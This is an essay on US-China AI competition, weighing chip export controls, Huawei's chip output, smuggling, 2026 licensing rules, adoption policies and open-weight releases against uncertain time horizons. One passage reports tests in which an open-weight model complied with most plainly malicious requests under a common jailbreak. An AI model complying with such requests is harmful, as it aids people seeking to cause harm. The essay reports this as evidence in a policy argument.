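Lifland doesn't think the American lead is long enough to make superintelligence safe with high confidence. He expects that to take many years of slower progress, far longer than any estimate of the lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

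This resembles the conditionally safe strategy in Han and colleagues' model, which starts carefully and then responds to what the rival does. It fails in their short race because both teams start level and the unsafe one gets ahead immediately. A country that starts several months ahead can be careful first without immediately falling behind, though it would have to find out quickly whether its rival was being careful too.

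A company's view of how long leads last also affects how much it expects a delay to set it back. A company might give up six weeks of its lead to test a model. If leads halve every year, its lead after three years will be only about five days shorter than it would have been without the delay, because most of those six weeks would have disappeared anyway. If leads grow by half every year, its lead will be about 20 weeks shorter. Two companies with the same lead and the same worries about safety could therefore make opposite decisions about testing if they disagree about whether leads shrink or grow.

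People who expect a short race often also have the strongest reasons to slow down. Amodei fears that AI could improve itself too quickly for people to control it, but the same speed makes each week of lead seem more valuable. A company can't address both concerns alone, so Amodei wants limits that would also bind its competitors. The July statement calls only for governments to develop the means to slow everyone down in case they need to.

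## Chip controls, adoption policy and the choice of time horizon

Governments face the same uncertainty as companies, and many of their policies take longer to work. Building a new chip industry or training a generation of engineers can take a decade or more. A policy can therefore work well if the competition ends in 2028 but backfire if it lasts until 2045. Controls on AI chips are the clearest example, because they hold back China's AI companies now but may help its chipmakers later.

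### The case for controlling chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire argues that computing power is the only part of AI in which the United States has a clear advantage. He thinks China is equal or ahead in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation.

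In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic describes two ways the year 2028 could turn out. In the first, the US government has closed the gaps in its chip controls and curbed the copying of American models. The best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a much better model in 2028, China has nothing like it until 2029 or 2030.

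In the second scenario, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China adopts AI faster than the United States does, and it sells cheap models and data centres to much of the world.

The first scenario relies on a feedback loop. Companies with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, and Anthropic expects this loop to strengthen as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic also wants the United States to have a long lead for safety reasons. Companies in a close race feel more pressure to skip tests, and Anthropic thinks the United States would have more influence over AI safety in China if it were well ahead.

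Anthropic says the competition has no finish line, but its argument depends on when transformative AI arrives. It expects this to happen by 2028, so controls that worked until about 2030 would cover the years that matter most. If transformative AI arrives in 2040 instead, the state of China's chip industry in the 2030s matters more. The second scenario is also close to the long-process view, since in it China gains ground by using slightly worse models more widely.

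### The case that controls create a competitor

Before the controls, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips because they could get better ones from Nvidia. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls have mainly sped up China's use of its own chips and equipment. The Chinese government has reportedly told companies to buy domestic products even when foreign ones are more advanced.

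Those customers also help Huawei improve. Epoch AI describes how Chinese AI companies could find weak points in Huawei's software as they push its chips to their limits. Huawei could then fix them, making its chips more useful to the next customer. The workshops in Arthur's model learn from each tractor in the same way, and here the controls give Huawei its early buyers. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the two Chinese chipmakers were set to dominate China's market for AI servers. An article in Tech Policy Press accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects, but argues that the delay is not a success if it produces a stronger competitor.

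The strength of this argument depends on what China would have done without the controls. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip fund years before they began. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) predicts that renewed American sales won't slow China's drive for self-sufficiency, because Beijing cares about chips for economic and military reasons. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against judging controls by anecdote. It discusses solar panels and electric cars, where Chinese companies came to lead the industry without comparable American controls.

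If China was always going to build its own chip industry, the controls aren't much to blame for it, and selling China chips wouldn't keep it dependent on American ones for long.

### When the rival overtakes

An example with invented numbers shows how much the verdict on chip controls depends on timing. Without controls, a rival country's computing power starts at 100 and grows by 20 percent a year. Controls cut the starting level to 40 but push the rival to build its own chips, so its computing power then grows by 40 percent a year.

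| Year | Without controls | With controls | Effect of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | −60% |
| 2 | 144 | 78 | −46% |
| 4 | 207 | 154 | −26% |
| 6 | 299 | 301 | +1% |
| 8 | 430 | 590 | +37% |
| 10 | 619 | 1,157 | +87% |

The two paths cross when 100 × 1.2^t = 40 × 1.4^t, which gives t = ln(2.5) / ln(1.4 / 1.2), or about 5.9 years. Two officials could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the controls. An official who expects the competition to end in year 3 would support them, because they leave the rival with 36 percent less computing power at that point. A colleague who expects it to end in year 10 would oppose them.

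The crossing point is very sensitive to how much the controls speed up the rival's growth.

| Rival's annual growth under controls | Years until it overtakes its uncontrolled path |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 |
| 40% | 5.9 |
| 30% | 11.4 |
| 25% | 22.4 |
| 20% | Never |

If Oxford Economics is right that China would pursue self-sufficiency with or without controls, the two growth rates are similar and the crossing point is far off.

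A ban on finished chips lowers the starting point, but it also gives local chipmakers the customers they need to grow. A ban on chipmaking machines slows that growth. Banning both could therefore postpone the crossing point for a long time, while banning only chips is more likely to produce the result in the first table.

The example treats computing power as a single total. If the numbers were instead the chips the rival obtained each year, it would have to make up for years of smaller purchases, and its total stock on that path would not overtake its stock on the other until year 10. The table also compares the rival only with itself, so the rival might be far behind the leader on both paths even in year 10.

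### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its total output would have the same processing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, while Nvidia's would equal 23 million of them.

Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign memory before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's capacity to make processors seems to be less of a problem. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, conservatively projected that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would increase its advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

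| Epoch AI's scenario | Huawei's output in H100 equivalents | Compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 million | Under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese-made memory only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled memory as Chinese | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

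The smuggling scenario is meant as an extreme case. It would require more than $40 billion of smuggled memory in one year, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

These estimates support Anthropic's claim that the gap in computing power will widen for the next few years, but they are weaker evidence about the 2030s. To reach the 2030 scenario, Huawei would have to roughly double its output every year from 2026, much faster growth than in the invented example. For comparison, McGuire calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so Huawei's output in the 2030 scenario would have at least four times the processing power of those three million chips.

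This puts the real crossing point at around 2029 at the earliest, and probably later, because without controls China would keep buying chips and the chips on offer would keep improving. On these figures, a government that expects the race to be over by 2028 can count the controls as a success, but one planning for 2040 can't yet tell whether they will be.

In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It had also raised the price of a current chip, the Ascend 950DT, by 60 percent. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of these chips in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. Leading Chinese laboratories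 still largely use Nvidia's chips for training, the most demanding work.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The controls have not completely cut China off from advanced chips. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. American officials and press reports say that DeepSeek trained a recent model on banned chips. The Straits Times describes the smuggling of Nvidia's most advanced chips as modest in quantity. Because smuggling is covert, any estimate of the total is largely guesswork.

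Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their leading models in data centres in South-East Asia. American law covered selling chips but not renting them out over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

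The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites an industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad while the rules on overseas subsidiaries were unclear. If this one source's estimate is even roughly right, offshore data centres have probably given Chinese companies a meaningful addition to what Huawei can supply. This would help explain how Chinese models stayed within months of American ones despite the large gap in chip production.

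Chips that can report their own location would make smuggling harder. The Cipher Brief quotes an analyst who thinks location checks could make smuggling negligible and says that Nvidia has reportedly built the technology. The White House's *AI Action Plan* recommends exploring them. The checks would not stop a Chinese company from legally renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where they are supposed to be.

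### The rules in late 2026

Washington has loosened its controls on direct sales to China and tightened those on indirect access. It made three main changes in 2026:

- In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar or weaker chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review.
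- In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that companies with headquarters in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever their data centres are.
- On 19 November, a new rule began to require licences for chips going to overseas data centres that could provide substantial computing power to Chinese companies.

The November rule also requires licences for covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees too great a risk of diversion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that covered use is limited to 12 million units of total processing performance at one data centre or group of linked ones, unless BIS approves more. That is about 760 H200 chips, far too few to train a frontier model. According to Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (2026), the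 rule also gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need additional safeguards.

The looser rule on direct sales has had little effect so far. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But in July a department official told Congress that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

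American policy may not be the only reason few chips reached China. In 2025 Beijing refused to let in a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, meant to get permission to buy better chips. But a government that expected a long competition might also give up some computing power now so that its own chipmakers could keep their customers. If so, Washington and Beijing could both want to limit the same sales because they have different time horizons.

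### Policies for spreading AI

A country that wants AI to spread can train people to use it, use it in government, sell it abroad, agree on standards, and give researchers and small firms access to computing power. Both governments are doing some of each.

The *AI Action Plan* opens by describing a race, but it also names slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as a bottleneck. It sets no national target for how many people or firms should use AI.

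China's AI+ Initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025, aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continues the initiative and aims to raise the core digital industries to 12.5 percent of national output.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Tax relief for employers who pay for AI training | AI lessons in schools; Beijing requires at least eight hours a year |
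| Standards | National standards for fields such as health care, energy and farming | More than 50 new national and industry standards planned by 2026 |
| Public sector | Access to leading models for federal employees who could benefit | AI in public services and local administration |
| Access to compute | A shared national resource for researchers | Vouchers from city governments for computing time |
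| Exports | Packages of chips, models and applications | Open-weight models, technical help for poorer countries and Huawei's chips |

China's plan doesn't define what counts as penetration for its 70 percent target, so a phone with an AI assistant that its owner never opens might qualify. The internet agency CNNIC counted 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, about 43 percent of the population and 87 million more than six months earlier. At that pace, the share would reach about 68 percent by the end of 2027. That would be close to the target if the target refers to people, but it would show little about how factories and hospitals had changed.

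Chinese planners have also set targets closer to real use. A January 2026 manufacturing plan calls for 1,000 advanced industrial AI agents and 500 exemplary uses in factories by 2027. But a ministry can meet such targets by counting demonstration projects, while productivity gains depend on how many ordinary factories copy them. Ding's historical cases suggest that widespread training does more to encourage this copying than demonstration projects do.

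American AI adoption is hard to credit to the *AI Action Plan*. Federal agencies got cheap access to chatbots in 2025, including ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, but that doesn't show that they used them. The share of American firms using AI hardly changed in the first months of 2026. Employers would have adopted a lot of AI without the plan, just as many Chinese users would have downloaded DeepSeek without the AI+ Initiative.

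### Selling AI abroad

President Trump ordered an American AI exports programme in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for particular uses, and the government helps with finance and diplomacy. A country that adopts a whole package would find it harder to switch later, so the programme makes most sense for someone who expects a long competition with some lock-in.

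The United States started with a large advantage. McGuire notes that the 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips it planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the processing power of Huawei's output that year. He found no Chinese company that owned and ran a large cluster of AI chips outside China. By September 2026 Huawei was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but it had too few chips even for its customers in China.

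Chip controls and chip exports can interfere with each other, though. The November rule singles out Malaysia, among other countries. A Malaysian company planning a data centre must now persuade Washington that its chips won't end up serving Chinese customers, and the delay gives it a reason to consider Huawei. According to EconoTimes, Trump said the day after the rule took effect that his administration would keep data centres from going abroad because China would otherwise end up with all of them. He gave no details and said he had not yet briefed his officials. If applied literally, this policy would end much of his own export programme.

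Washington could reduce the conflict by deciding quickly on licences and approving any buyer that lets inspectors count its chips. Anthropic supports both tighter controls and more exports, and these positions are consistent as long as honest buyers can get chips without much trouble.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The proposal contrasts with China's reputation as the open side in this competition, which comes from giving away many of its best models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

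Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

A country that believed only in diffusion would have little use for such a list. Under the draft, Beijing could keep winning users with cheap open models while holding back anything that proved unusually valuable. This fits with signs that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models closed. It also gives developers abroad a reason to worry, since the successor to a Chinese model they can download today might need a licence.

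The 15th Five-Year Plan also combines the two views. It calls for spreading AI and for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Neither government has committed to one time horizon. The United States promotes adoption and exports even as it talks about a race, and China is trying to catch up at the frontier while talking about adoption.

### Measures that suit either horizon

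Some policies are worth having whether the competition lasts three years or thirty, and security against theft is the best example. A thief who copied a model's weights could quickly wipe out the leader's advantage in a short race. Security also matters in a long competition, because companies have more reason to invest in research if rivals can't steal the results.

More electricity also helps in both cases. A shortage of power can hold up a data centre that is needed next year, and new power lines will still be useful in 2050, even to industries unrelated to AI. The risk is in building something that serves a single customer, such as a gas plant beside a data centre that later closes.

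Training people takes longer to produce benefits. A course that begins in 2027 would have little effect on a contest that ends in 2028, but it would do no harm, and short courses can help sooner. People who understand AI are also useful in an emergency, because governments need them to judge what companies claim about their models.

Monitoring costs the least and may be the most valuable policy, because it helps show which time horizon is correct. Governments could require frontier companies to report how much of their research AI carries out, how fast their unreleased models are improving and how much computing power they use to build the next ones. Officials would get some warning if the figures showed an accelerating feedback loop, and would otherwise have good reason to ignore further claims that the race will be decided within a year.

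### Measures that pull in opposite directions

| Policy | If a short race decides the matter | If the competition lasts decades |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing open weights | Hands rivals a finished model | Wins users and speeds up adoption |
| Keeping research secret | Helps preserve a lead | Slows down one's own firms and universities too |
| Concentrating chips at the frontier | Gives the best chance of arriving first | Leaves fewer chips for everyone else |

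Of these, the release of open weights is the hardest to reverse. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and no government can recall the copies. Anthropic cites tests in which DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model, complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. It also reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models, but the figures are still worrying.

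Whether a government should encourage an open release can depend on how capable the model is. Publishing a model that is a year behind the frontier gives rivals little they don't already have, and it helps hospitals, universities and small firms. Publishing the best model in the world is much riskier if people expect it to speed up AI research or find weaknesses in software. A government could therefore encourage most open releases and delay only those that set a new record in a dangerous skill.

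Secrecy does harm even in a short race, because it keeps outside researchers from finding faults and makes it harder for governments to see whether a feedback loop has begun. Companies can avoid some of this harm by showing their work to cleared inspectors without publishing it.

China faces a harder choice than the United States over how to use its chips. Nvidia makes about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei, so American companies can train frontier models and still serve hundreds of millions of users. In China, training a frontier model often takes chips that a factory or hospital could have used. The controls thus make it harder for China to pursue frontier training and wide adoption at once, which counts in their favour whether AI competition is a short race or a long process. But they may also push Beijing towards efficient models and wide use, where the largest gains would come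 if the long-process view is right.

### Choosing without knowing the horizon

A government that wrongly prepares for a short race gives up chip sales, annoys countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and may strengthen China's chip industry. It may also encourage its own companies to hurry and spend less time on safety. If a government wrongly prepares for a long process, a rival or a single company might gain abilities that nobody else can match while officials are still planning training programmes. People who take the race view seriously think the effects of this second mistake could be permanent.

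Let S be the harm from ignoring a short race that turns out to be real, and L the harm from preparing for one that never comes. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of a short race is greater than L / (L + S). If S is five times L, a ratio invented for illustration, the threshold is 1 / 6, or about 17 percent. Even Ege Erdil's estimate of about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 would then narrowly justify some preparation.

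The rule is easy to abuse, however. Anyone who sets S at a thousand times L can justify almost any policy on a probability of one in a thousand. The rule also treats the probability as fixed, although preparing for a race can help start one. If American controls convince Beijing that AI will decide which country dominates, Beijing may put more money into the frontier and less into adoption. The rule is therefore more useful for identifying disagreements than for choosing a policy. It also works better for individual measures than for a whole strategy, since monitoring costs so little that almost any probability justifies it, while a trade ban requires a much higher probability.

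Measures that a government can undo are usually preferable. A licence rule can change in weeks, as the January rule on H200s did. But lifting a control doesn't restore the earlier situation. Chinese companies have invested in domestic chips partly because they no longer trust American supply, and not all of them would abandon those chips if Nvidia returned. A control that is repeatedly imposed and lifted may be worse than either a firm control or none, because it gives Huawei customers without keeping many chips out of China.

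Governments can also set different timetables for different policies. They could keep the tightest controls on the machines and memory that would take China longest to replace, and review the controls on finished chips every year. They could start training programmes and power line construction now, because these take years to produce benefits. In RAND's simulations, restrictions worked better before the gap had grown, so it would be a mistake to postpone every hard decision until the evidence is complete.

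Officials should state in advance what evidence would lead them to change the policy at a review. Otherwise they can treat any result as support for the controls. They can say the controls are working if China falls behind and need tightening if it catches up. The figures below are rough suggestions.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests show AI progress at least three times as fast for six months | A short race is more likely | Tighten security and chip controls, and use any agreed means of slowing research |
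| Huawei's output passes 10% of Nvidia's using Chinese memory | The controls are losing their effect | Relax controls on ordinary chips and concentrate on machines |
| Leading Chinese companies train their best models on Chinese chips | Huawei has gained the customers it needs | Expect less from further bans on chips |
| China has far fewer chips, but its models stay only months behind | Chips matter less than expected, or the controls leak | Check for leaks first, then rely less on controls |
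| AI agents become reliable but firms still adopt them slowly | Organisations are the bottleneck | Move money from the frontier to training and standards |

The fourth sign is already partly visible. Distillation, smuggling and rented chips may explain it. If so, the November rule and the new defences against distillation should lengthen the lag during 2027. If both work as intended and the lag stays the same, Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months will look much less achievable. In that case, the case for controls will depend more on how many people China can serve with AI than on how good its best model is.
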